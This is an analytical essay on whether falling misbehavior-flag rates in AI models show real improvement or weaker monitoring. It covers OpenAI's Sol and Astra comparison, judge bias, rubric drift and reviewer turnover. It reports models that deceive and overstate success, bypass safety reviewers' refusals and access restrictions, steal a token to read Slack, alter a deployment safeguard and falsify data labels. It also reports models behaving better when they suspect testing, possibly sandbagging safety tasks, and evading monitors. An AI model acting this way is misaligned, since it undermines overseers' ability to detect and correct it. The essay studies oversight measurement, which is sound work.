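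These eight upgrades may still be real improvements, since the test results leaned toward the new version in six of them. No judge confidently preferred a version that the tests showed to be worse. A judge whose errors didn't depend on the agent would have disagreed with the tests more often, in about 33% of comparisons rather than 18%. Constant error shrinks the measured differences between versions, so such a judge would presumably miss many real improvements. The real judges were biased toward newer versions, and since most of those were better, the bias often pushed them toward the right conclusion.

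On average, differential error added 6.8 points to the new version's measured advantage (95% interval 5.8 to 7.7). The judges' general weakness reduced it by about 4 points, leaving the advantage overstated by 2.8 points. Half of the true differences were smaller than 5 points, so a bias of this size matters.

Li's sample provides little evidence about reversals in which a worse version looks better, because the tests found no clear decline in any of the 20 pairs. A bias toward newer versions does little harm as long as those versions are improving.

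### When judges underrate the better model

Reviewer error doesn't always favor the stronger model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used each judge model's answers as the answer key for other models. Their data included 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

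Both errors follow from how the scoring works. When a weaker model makes the same mistake as the judge, the judge marks the answer correct. This happens often because models make similar errors. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. But the judge marks a stronger model wrong for correctly answering a question that the judge got wrong. A judge that is right 80% of the time would give a perfect model a score of 80%, and every answer it flagged as wrong would be correct. If a developer kept the same judge after its models became more accurate than the judge, their scores would level off or even fall while the models were still improving.

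The difference from Li's result probably comes from what the judge sees. Here it sees no argument or code that could persuade it, so its verdict depends on whether its own answer is right. Judges that read a full solution can be persuaded by a wrong one, and they can also get their own answer wrong. Zhou, Xu and colleagues noticed that judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were given. On hard problems, 39% of wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own working. In another of Li's datasets, one judge rejected so many of the better agent's successes that it ranked the worse agent first.

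For misbehavior, the risk of underrating a model seems greatest when judging requires knowledge the judge may lack. A judge that compares a model's factual claims with its own beliefs could flag true statements as lies once the model has more knowledge than the judge. False flags have a large effect when misbehavior is rare (see the previous section), so a few could hide a real improvement. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error against true labels separately for each model-judge pair.

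### Do people have the same trouble with successive models?

There is little direct evidence on whether human reviewers miss more when the model is newer and more capable. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied several model families as developers made them larger and easier to instruct. According to AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concluded that people rely too much on models and fail to recognize wrong results at different levels of difficulty. That is a reason to distrust human supervision in general, but it doesn't show that people miss more with each release.

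In a more recent human study, *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), stronger models harmed people's answers less often, but this doesn't show that people miss fewer of those models' errors. Participants answered questions, read a model's analysis and could then revise their answers. Reading the analysis harmed their answers in 2.4% of cases for GPT-5.1, 1.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.6% for a small Llama model. These are shares of all cases, including those where the model was right. A stronger model gives people fewer wrong analyses, so its harm rate can be low even if each wrong analysis is more convincing. Comparing the models as this section does would require the share of *wrong* analyses that people accepted.

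Other work makes it plausible that people would struggle more with newer models. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which a fluent model can supply even when its answer is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably. If reviewers trust each new model more than the last, their sensitivity could fall even when the outputs haven't changed, although the experiment didn't test that.

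Human reviewers may also miss a larger share of misbehavior when it is rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible too. At the experiment's miss rates, if a model's true rate of misbehavior fell from 10% to 1%, the share of outputs correctly flagged would fall from 8.4% to 0.7%, a twelvefold drop instead of a tenfold one. The effect exaggerates real improvements but can't create the appearance of one when the true rate hasn't changed. It shouldn't affect an automated judge that labels every output separately.

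### From wrong answers to deception

A reviewer looking for deception, like one of Li's judges, has to decide from the output whether something is wrong, usually without a decisive test. If honest mistakes become harder to spot as models improve, deliberate lies should too, and perhaps more so, because a lie works only if it is convincing. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimated success rates for weaker AI systems overseeing stronger ones in four games, including the deception game Mafia. The rates fell as the overseen systems became stronger.

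Detectors of AI-written text are a looser analogy, since they also look for something that may be harder to find in newer models' output. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), detectors built on the newest generation of models performed best overall, but their miss rate rose to 13.4% on text from that same generation. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), which covers 23 model versions, argues that a detector's accuracy means little unless one knows which versions it was last checked against.

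The argument is weaker for misbehavior that leaves a record. If an agent deletes a file without permission, a reviewer who sees the log doesn't need to be good at judging arguments to notice it. More capable agents might hide such actions better, but the coding studies don't test that.

The size of the effect in these studies also doesn't carry over to a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and sees its actions. Li's judges read patches they couldn't run, and their typical J in the release comparisons was only 0.19 to 0.38. Wen and colleagues gave people only a few minutes. The monitor has much more information, so its sensitivity may change less from one version to the next, as long as the reasoning remains informative.

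Developers often test a monitor on misbehavior they have planted, and such tests may not reveal a loss of sensitivity. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. This kind of probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model trained to write them when it saw a trigger (an AUROC of 99.3%, where 50% is chance), but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model's wrong programs. The RLHF-trained model was unusual, for the reasons Chandna and colleagues give, but the comparison still suggests that failures that emerge in training can look quite different from planted ones.

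Coding errors and misbehavior differ most in how they relate to capability. A more capable coding agent fails less, almost by definition, so the judges' bias toward strong agents usually favored the correct verdict. But a more capable model doesn't necessarily deceive less. By the previous section's rule, a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 37% would hide a 60% rise in deception. That fall is about as large as the gap between Li's stronger and weaker agents.

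## Did misalignment flags fall in recent OpenAI models, or did the monitor see less?

Deception very likely fell between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, although the exact size of the fall is unknown. OpenAI's newer comparison, published in September 2026, is between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, and is harder to interpret. Astra probably misbehaves less than Sol, but the monitor probably also caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehavior.

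### Why one precision figure can't serve two models

OpenAI doesn't say which model produced the conversations behind its monitor's 81% precision and 84% recall, or what share of them were deceptive. A reader might apply both figures to o3 and gpt-5-thinking alike, but precision varies with the true rate:

precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

If deception becomes rarer while s and f stay the same, correct flags shrink in proportion to p but false flags barely change, so precision falls.

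The table below assumes that the two figures hold for o3's ordinary traffic. The middle column shows what happens if the monitor makes errors at the same rates on gpt-5-thinking, and the last column shows what would be needed to keep the same precision.

| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking, same s and f | gpt-5-thinking, same precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Correct flags, share of all responses | 3.9% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
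| False flags, share of all responses | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 81% | 55% | 81% |
| True deception rate | 4.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% |

If error rates stayed constant, deception fell by 70%, so the 56% drop in flags understates the improvement. Precision could stay at 81% only if the false-flag rate also fell by more than half, and there is no obvious reason for such a fall.

The o3 column is itself a guess. If half of the internal dataset was deceptive, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% would imply a false-flag rate of about 20%, but the monitor flagged a far smaller share of ordinary responses. So either far less than half of the dataset was deceptive, or its innocent conversations were unusually hard to judge.

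On the o3 column's assumptions, false flags can account for at most 0.9 points of the 2.7-point drop. For errors to explain the whole drop, with the two models equally deceptive, recall would have had to fall from 84% to 45% if false flags had disappeared completely, or to 26% if they had stayed at 0.9 points. The previous estimate of 37%, which ignored false flags, lies between the two.

A loss that large is still hard to believe, because gpt-5-thinking's reasoning was easier to monitor than o3's. OpenAI also found that gpt-5-thinking was about as bad as o3 at following users' instructions about what to write in its reasoning.

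Results also improved on other tests. The deception rate fell from 47% to 17% on impossible coding tasks, and from 61% to 11% on browsing tasks with broken tools. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on similar situations and rewarded it for admitting failure, so these drops may be larger than ordinary users would see. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a public benchmark that includes unanswerable questions. The share of those questions that the model properly declined to answer rose from 44% to 53%.

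OpenAI also sorted the flagged responses by type of deception. The rate fell for every type except leaving out citations that the system prompt required, and in many of those cases there was nothing relevant to cite. This rules out the possibility that the total fell only because the monitor stopped recognizing one common type, but a general loss of sensitivity in the monitor could produce the same pattern.

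### What OpenAI counted for Sol and Astra

For the newer comparison, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had both models generate a new one. Another language model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. A monitor then assigned each result a category of misbehavior and a severity from 0 to 4. Since both models were given the same tasks, a change in users or workload can't explain the difference.

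Severity 3 is behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor raised 73 flags at this level or above for Sol (0.135% of tasks) and 34 for Astra (0.063%), a drop of 53%. It raised none for either model at severity 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Flags at severity 1 or 2, for behavior such as overstating success, fell 30%, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%.

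There are few enough serious flags for chance to affect the size of the drop from Sol to Astra. Treating the flags as independent counts gives a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% for the drop in the underlying flag rate, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

By the break-even rule, the monitor's sensitivity on Astra would have to be 34/73, or 47%, of its sensitivity on Sol to explain the whole decline. That assumes no false flags. If about a fifth of Sol's flags were false, the answer depends on what happened to the false flags for Astra:

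| False flags | Correct flags, Sol | Correct flags, Astra | Sensitivity remaining if misbehavior didn't fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for either model | 73 | 34 | 47% |
| 15 for each model | 58 | 19 | 33% |
| 15 for Sol, none for Astra | 58 | 34 | 59% |

In every row, the monitor would have to miss a lot more than it used to, but a smaller drop in sensitivity would still distort the trend. If sensitivity fell to 75% of its former level and false flags were negligible, serious misbehavior would have fallen by 38% rather than 53%.

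The low-severity flags help a little in choosing between these possibilities. If sensitivity had fallen to 47% at every level of severity, low-severity flags would also have fallen by 53%, unless low-severity misbehavior had risen by about half. Nothing else OpenAI published suggests such a rise, so a uniform drop that large looks unlikely. A smaller uniform drop remains possible. If sensitivity had fallen to 70% at every level, that would explain the entire drop in low-severity flags and a good part of the drop in serious ones.

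The number of low-severity flags is also nearly useless for detecting a change in how the monitor grades severity. Suppose the monitor had moved 39 of Astra's actions from severity 3 to severity 2 because the accompanying reasoning made them sound more acceptable. Serious flags would have fallen by exactly the reported amount, but Astra's total of about 7,400 low-severity flags would have been only half a percent higher.

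### What happens when there is less reasoning to read

As in the o3 comparison, the monitor judged the models' chains of thought, so the flags depend on how much of their reasoning the models write down. Many actions are ambiguous without a stated intention. An agent that wrongly reports that its tests passed may have misread the output or may be lying, and a monitor can often tell which only if the agent's reasoning mentions the failure.

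Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehavior when the model's reasoning shows its intention and 40% when it doesn't. If the reasoning shows the intention in 80% of the old model's cases and 40% of the new one's, sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. This is the same drop to three quarters as in the calculation above, and it can happen without the model trying to hide anything.

Astra's reasoning is less informative. OpenAI's launch-day overview describes the monitoring findings as largely based on adversarial tests, in which testers push the model to avoid detection. Astra generally evaded detection better than Sol in those tests. The system card also covers tests without that pressure. These matter more here because the simulated coding tasks didn't ask the models to evade a monitor.

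In the ordinary tests, a monitor judges what the model did, such as whether a planted hint changed the model's answer, and OpenAI compares that judgment with a reference label. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, and monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse too. Only monitors that saw actions and outputs without the reasoning did better on Astra.

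Most of the loss came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which was more often empty or nearly empty and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared long reasoning passages of equal length, but that comparison favors Astra more than ordinary use would. At the same medium effort setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every test environment.

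Less reasoning can also mean fewer false flags. On one set of impossible coding tasks, monitors wrongly flagged some of Sol's harmless runs because its reasoning included things that looked suspicious, such as hacks it had tried and then undone. If something similar happened in the simulation, part of Sol's higher count was false flags, as in the last row of the table above. Both kinds of error would then have made Astra look better relative to Sol.

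It's unclear how much this mattered in the simulation, because OpenAI gives no separate error rates for the simulation's monitor on Sol and Astra. OpenAI's monitorability scores can't be put directly into the break-even rule, because they combine sensitivity with the rate of correct passes and come from different tasks.

Williams and colleagues offer some indirect reassurance. They used public chats to forecast how often GPT-5-series models would misbehave in deployment. For the kinds of misbehavior where graders normally read the reasoning, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.5 when graders could read it and 3.1 when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Losing the reasoning evidently didn't make the measurements worthless. But errors that large could easily hide a moderate loss of sensitivity, and chats are a poor guide to coding agents.

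Checking a forecast after release wouldn't settle the question either, because Williams and colleagues apply the same graders to the simulated conversations and the real traffic. If the graders miss some kind of misbehavior in the simulation, they will also miss it in deployment, and the forecast will look accurate.

### Evidence from what Astra did

The best evidence for a real improvement comes from tests that depend on the model's actions rather than its explanations. OpenAI ran several on both models:

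| Behavior | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software, default settings | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The figures in the first three rows are for maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after Astra's training had finished, so it can't have trained Astra on them. The workplace result, which fell by 62%, is perhaps the most useful for judging the simulation, because it covers familiar kinds of software and harms such as data leaks and unauthorized purchases. A fall of that size in coding work would be enough to explain the drop in serious flags, even if the monitor had lost no sensitivity.

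Many of the serious cases in the simulation also left a record. In one, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment safeguard so it could release unreviewed code. OpenAI thinks highly destructive actions would usually be detectable even by a monitor that couldn't read the reasoning. It is less confident about subtle misbehavior, where deliberate sabotage can look like an honest mistake.

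The individual categories don't show whether misbehavior fell or the monitor missed more of it. Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty fell, as they would if Astra's intentions had become harder to read. Flags for credential searches, which leave obvious traces, rose. But flags for exfiltration (moving data where it shouldn't go) also fell, and exfiltration should leave traces too.

In all of these tests, Astra may behave better when it suspects that it is being tested. Its reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6% of tasks in the simulation, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI dropped every task on which either model had expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check helps, but it finds only suspicions that the models wrote down, and Astra writes down less.

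Apollo Research's test results are also hard to interpret. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Poor monitoring is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but Astra's awareness of being tested might, which is why Apollo was not much reassured by low rates like this one.

### What the critics dispute

OpenAI called Astra the world's most "aligned" model. The AI news outlet Transformer called that claim irresponsible because it considered the most important evidence questionable. Transformer pointed to Astra's weaker monitorability and its awareness of tests. It also quoted researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a sudden drop to nearly zero in specific misbehaviors suggests "papering over specific problems" rather than a change in the model's underlying drives.

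Much of Greenblatt's objection concerns why Astra behaves better rather than whether it does. A model could misbehave half as often and still have untrustworthy motives. The part that bears on the trend is that training against detected misbehavior may leave undetected misbehavior in place. The planted-target test is some evidence against the narrowest version of this concern, because OpenAI says it built no training environments to match that test. But OpenAI did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions wherever they came up in training, and it could penalize only what it detected.

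Critics also cite a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 simulated cybersecurity exercises when the instructions didn't mention internet access. That rate is alarming, but OpenAI's account gives no matching figure for Sol, Astra's predecessor, so we can't tell much from it about which model is better.

The hardest worry to dismiss is covert underperformance, which OpenAI expects it would probably fail to catch reliably. Marcus Williams of OpenAI, the deployment-simulation study's first author, told readers that he was "very worried" about Astra deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it doesn't like, according to Transformer. For that kind of misbehavior, a low flag count would be weak evidence even if every other number in the comparison were right.

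## What does revising or rereading the rubric do to a trend?

OpenAI scored Sol and Astra with the same monitor and categories, so a rubric change can't explain the drop in flags between them. Trends across several releases rarely have this advantage, because developers rewrite their rubrics. Even an unchanged rubric can become ambiguous when a new model does something the rubric's writers didn't foresee.

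### New definitions, clearer instructions and new behavior

To measure deception in coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted misleading claims in the model's final response, such as false reports that it had finished a step, checked its work or was still working in the background. Suppose OpenAI decided that false claims in progress messages, which the model sends while it is still working, should count too. That would be a new definition of deception, and it would change the true rate itself. In this invented example, the reviewers make no mistakes at all:

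| Share of tasks with a false claim | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the final response | 1.0% | 0.5% | −50% |
| Only in a progress message | 1.0% | 2.0% | +100% |
| In either place | 2.0% | 2.5% | +25% |

Deception fell from 1.0% to 0.5% between the two releases under the narrow definition but rose from 2.0% to 2.5% under the broad one. Both trends are correct. However, a developer that switched from the narrow definition to the broad one between releases would compare 1.0% with 2.5% and report a rise that is wrong under either definition. Measuring the reviewers' error rates wouldn't help, because the reviewers made no errors.

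Clearer instructions can also change the flag rate when the definition stays the same. Suppose OpenAI told its reviewers that it had always counted "all tests pass" as a false report if the model ran only some of the tests. The true rate would not change, but reviewers would catch cases they used to miss. With a true rate of 1% and a false-flag rate of 0.2%, raising sensitivity from 60% to 80% would raise the flag rate from 0.8% to 1.0%, making the model look 25% worse.

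OpenAI gives this sort of guidance to the monitor that looks for models gaming their oversight. For the hacking test with a planted target, it instructs the monitor not to assume that a model knows the target is planted just because the model knows it is being tested. Without this instruction, the monitor would probably raise more false alarms.

It can be hard to tell a clarification from a new definition. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a school test whose top score originally required a thorough and accurate explanation with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revised rubric asked for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this type improved agreement between raters by up to 30%, apparently without making the scores less valid. But higher agreement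 doesn't show that the raters are still measuring the same thing. The new wording also dropped the demand for thoroughness, so some students may have earned the top score for answers that the old rubric would have marked down.

Suppose the rubric doesn't change, but the new version hands some of its work to helper agents. A helper claims to have run the tests when it hasn't, and the main agent tells the user, "I checked the tests." The statement is false, but the main agent had some reason to believe it. Reviewers will disagree about whether this is a false report of checking or an honest mistake. Until someone decides how the rubric applies to delegated work, these outputs have no agreed reference label, so nobody can measure reviewers' sensitivity or false-flag rate on them. If the old version never delegated, the problem won't show up in its figures.

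### Why reviewers keep changing their criteria

It is hard to write a rubric once and never revise it, because people often discover what they mean by a criterion only while applying it. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this *criteria drift*. They watched nine experienced programmers use a tool that builds automated checks from a person's criteria and grades. The participants graded lists of people, companies and other entities that a language model had extracted from tweets.

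Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't anticipated, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, required extracted entities to be proper nouns. At first they rejected any list with even one exception, but after seeing how much the lists varied, they wanted to accept lists of mostly proper nouns. Others had to work out whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike", and one of them thought it was "hard to know until you see it".

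This was a small study of an easy task, and it didn't measure how much the drift would have changed a flag rate. But the problem seems likely to be worse for deception, where reviewers have to judge how misleading a statement is and sometimes what the model intended. Shankar and colleagues also doubted that more grading would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. A new model produces new outputs, so the drift can start again with each release.

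*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found drift among both domain experts and lay users. Once they began reviewing outputs, they paid less attention to some of their earlier concerns, possibly because concrete examples narrowed their focus. Language models also tended to base criteria on the outputs they saw. The study raises the question of how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a response to the peculiarities of those outputs.

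The right remedy for a trend depends on why reviewers changed the rubric. If they have worked out what they meant all along, the revised rubric is better, and the developer should apply it to the old version's outputs as well. If they have merely become used to the model's faults, the revised rubric is more lenient because the model was bad, and adopting it would hide the problem. The proper-noun case could be an example of either. Reviewers who have read hundreds of slightly exaggerated claims about testing could likewise decide that only the serious ones are deceptive, and the flag rate would fall without any change in the model.

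Reviewers who try to stay consistent may give grades they disagree with. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice gave an output a bad grade only to match earlier grades, without believing that it was bad. Grading this way makes labels easier to compare over time, but they no longer record what the reviewer thinks. A developer needs both the old standard, for continuity, and the best current one.

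### A rule that one judge enforced

In one case from Li's study of automated judges, the reading of a rubric reversed a comparison between two agents. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted each of 108 retail tasks four times on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that gives agents a written policy to follow. The benchmark's reward, which served as the reference label, checks only whether the company's database ends up in the correct state. By that measure, GPT-4o succeeded in 62% of attempts and Claude in 71%, which put GPT-4o 9.0 points behind (95% interval 2.5 to 16.0). When GPT-6 Sol judged the same conversations, GPT-4o was 17.8 points ahead (11.8 to 24.1).

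The likely cause is a procedural rule in the policy that an agent should not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation, averaging 7.4 times per successful retail conversation. GPT-4o did it in 43% of its successful retail conversations, averaging 0.5 times. The reward doesn't depend on the rule, but the judges received the policy and a prompt asking whether the agent had followed it. Across retail and airline tasks, GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its 350 rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its 236 rejections of GPT-4o's.

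There are enough of those citations to explain the bias. Judging by the success rates, GPT-6 Sol rejected about 90% of Claude's successes and 68% of GPT-4o's. If it had accepted every conversation in which it cited the rule, it would have rejected only about 61% of Claude's. The explanation is tentative, because Li looked for it after seeing the results and identified the citations by keyword, and a judge's stated reason may not be its real one.

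Whether GPT-6 Sol was wrong depends on the standard. Measured against the reward, its rejections of successful conversations are false flags. But the rule is in the policy, and GPT-6 Sol was asked about the policy, so a strict reading is easy to defend. The reward is also an incomplete standard, since an agent can break important rules and still leave the database correct. Li concludes that the stricter judge is "not necessarily wrong" and that developers must choose a standard before they calibrate a judge. This seems right, because calibrating GPT-6 Sol against the reward would treat every enforcement of the rule as a mistake, which makes sense only if the developer doesn't care about the rule.

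Even so, GPT-6 Sol didn't apply the strict standard consistently. It accepted about 40 of Claude's successes, although every Claude conversation broke the rule. It also never cited the rule against GPT-4o's successes, although well over 100 of them broke it. If success in retail had required both a correct database and no breach of this rule, Claude would have scored 0% and GPT-4o about 35%. That would put GPT-4o about 35 points ahead, whereas it is 9 points behind on outcomes alone. The judge's figure of 17.8 points doesn't match either standard.

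The other three judges received the same prompt and put Claude ahead in retail by 11.3 to 21.1 points, so the prompt evidently left a lot of room for interpretation. Asking separate questions about the result and the procedure would have made the disagreement visible and let evaluators decide how much each breach matters. Combining a message with a tool call is usually harmless, but issuing a refund without a required confirmation could be the unauthorized action they are looking for.

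GPT-4o and Claude come from different developers, so this is not a trend between versions. But successive models can also differ in habits like this one, and a developer that moved from an agent with GPT-4o's habits to one with Claude's could see the same reversal.

### Coding the same cases under both rubrics

A developer that has kept its old outputs can isolate the effect of a new rubric by having the same reviewers score the same outputs under both versions, as Fogliato and colleagues did. Health statisticians call this double coding or bridge coding and have used it for decades when the rules for classifying deaths change. Re-labeling, which a later section covers, changes the reviewers rather than the rubric.

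The United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 and ICD-10) for deaths from 1999 onward. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, a drop of 30.7%. To find out how much of this was real, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, used about 1.85 million death certificates from 1996 that had codes under both revisions. For each cause they calculated a *comparability ratio*:

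comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

For influenza and pneumonia, the ratio was 0.6982. Multiplying the 1998 count by this ratio gives 64,144 deaths, so the decline was only 0.7% on a comparable basis. The CDC's *Comparability ratio* gives a nearly identical final ratio of 0.6974.

Nearly all of the apparent decline came from an ICD-10 rule that treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did. When a certificate lists pneumonia together with heart disease or a stroke, for example, coders are now more likely to name the other condition as the underlying cause. The change barely affected influenza alone, which had a ratio of 1.0088.

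For misbehavior, the equivalent ratio is the number of outputs flagged under the new rubric divided by the number flagged under the old one, in the same sample. For a change from Fogliato and colleagues' loosest standard of evidence to their strictest, the ratio was below 0.5. A developer making that change could multiply its old flag rate by the ratio before comparing it with the new rate.

The ratio shows the net effect of the new rubric as reviewers apply it, including their misreadings and mistakes. For example, ICD-10 coders at first counted a death as a motor vehicle death only if the certificate explicitly mentioned a motor vehicle, which gave a ratio of 0.8527. US officials then decided that an accident on a highway or road would also qualify. This raised the ratio to 0.9754, so most of the apparent 15% drop had come from the earlier reading of the new rules.

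A ratio close to 1 can also hide many changes that cancel out. For cancer, the ratio was 1.0068, although a substantial number of deaths moved into the category from pneumonia and others moved out. Developers should therefore publish, along with the ratio, how many outputs only the old rubric flags and how many only the new one flags.

Double coding is much easier for AI developers than it was for the statisticians, because an automated judge can run twice, once with each rubric. The statisticians' coding software rejected more than 450,000 of the 1996 certificates, which then needed manual work. Miniño and Anderson, in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability*, report that the finished file covers about 2.3 million deaths, with ICD-10 codes missing for only 0.9%. With human reviewers, recovering the old standard is harder, because some of it may never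 have been written down. For example, the participants who relaxed their proper-noun criterion could have done so without changing its wording.

### Why the ratio may not hold for the next model

A comparability ratio depends on the mix of cases used to calculate it. For Alzheimer's disease, the ratio from the 1996 deaths was 1.5536, mainly because ICD-10 moved nearly all deaths classified as presenile dementia into Alzheimer's. Between 1996 and 1998, presenile dementia deaths rose by 32%, from 11,877 to 15,672, while deaths that ICD-9 classified as Alzheimer's rose by only 6%, from 21,397 to 22,725. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio was probably at least 1.69 for 1998 deaths and could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999 deaths.

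The rules hadn't changed in those three years, but the ratio had gone out of date. Applying the 1996 ratio to the 1998 count gives about 35,300 deaths, but adding the two categories gives about 38,400. An analyst using the old ratio would have seen a false jump of about 9% on top of any real increase.

The mix of misbehavior can change much faster than the mix of causes of death. In the deception example at the start of this section, the broad definition doubles the old version's rate, from 1.0% to 2.0%, but multiplies the new version's by five, from 0.5% to 2.5%. Suppose a developer scores the old version under both definitions but the new one only under the broad definition. To extend the narrow-definition series, it divides the new version's 2.5% by 2 and gets 1.25%. Deception under the narrow definition then seems to have risen by 25%, when it actually fell by half.

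Double-coding a sample from *each* version gives every version its own rate under both rubrics, so nobody has to assume a ratio. A ratio measured on chat conversations could also be wrong for coding agents, just as the CDC warns that its ratios may not suit particular age, race or sex groups, whose mix of causes may differ.

When OpenAI changes some of its evaluations, it publishes new scores for earlier models next to the latest model's scores. The Astra card repeats the GPT-5.6 card's warning that other scores from previous cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable to these most recent results." New scores are better than a conversion ratio, but they may describe a later version of the older model than the one OpenAI launched. To find the long-run trend, a reader then has to separate the effects of model updates from those of evaluation updates.

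In the Astra card, OpenAI replaced the label "undermining evaluation validity" with "oversight gaming", a more specific term for what it was measuring, and removed a comparison plot to reduce confusion. Without the same outputs scored under both descriptions, readers can't tell whether the boundary of the category moved. OpenAI later added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests, so readers can compare Astra's scores on the old and new versions. As with Alzheimer's, the shift in Astra's scores may be quite different from the shift in Sol's.

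## How do human reviewers change through turnover, experience and fatigue?

Even if a developer never changes its rubric, the reviewers who apply it will change. Some leave and are replaced, while those who stay learn the job, get tired or pick up their colleagues' habits. Turnover and changes in individual reviewers can both shift the flag rate, but they need different checks. Retesting the same reviewers would show if they had become more lenient, but it would miss a change caused by hiring.

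### A pool can change when nobody in it does

Suppose half of a developer's reviewers catch 80% of misbehavior and the other half catch 50%. If they share the work equally, the pool's sensitivity is 65%. Then many of the better reviewers leave, and by the next release they make up a fifth of the pool. Sensitivity falls to 56% (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50%), although each kind of reviewer is as good as before. If false flags are negligible, the number of flags falls by about 14% even if the new model misbehaves as often as the old one.

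False flags can make this worse. The reviewers who catch more misbehavior may be stricter overall, and so also flag more acceptable outputs. Suppose they flag 0.4% of acceptable outputs while the others flag 0.1%. If 1% of outputs are misbehavior, the same turnover lowers the flag rate from 0.90% to 0.72%, a drop of 20%.

A pool's sensitivity can change even if nobody leaves, because it depends on how many outputs each person labels. A pool split evenly between the two groups would also have a sensitivity of 56% if the less sensitive half worked four times as fast.

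Some direct evidence shows that the makeup of a reviewer pool affects safety labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined harm ratings from the PluriHarms dataset. With only a few ratings per prompt, leaving out the most inconsistent raters raised the average rating and flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some verdicts would probably have flipped if the same number of raters had been left out at random, since losing a few ratings can overturn a narrow majority. But random removal wouldn't be expected to push the average in one direction. The raters' demographics, politics and psychology explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so hiring replacements with similar backgrounds might not keep a pool stable.

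Annotation workforces can change quickly, both in size and in the kinds of people who do the labeling. Amazon scheduled Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small paid tasks, to close on September 30, 2026. It once had more than 500,000 workers, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists AI training and content moderation among the jobs she and others did there. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that Elon Musk's company xAI had cut more than 500 data labelers to make room for better-paid specialists, and that the data company Scale AI had cut a team of generalist contractors.

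Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that Mercor, which hires professionals to produce and rate training data, has ended thousands of contracts and restarted the work at lower pay. The people who accept the lower pay may not be a random sample of those who did the work before.

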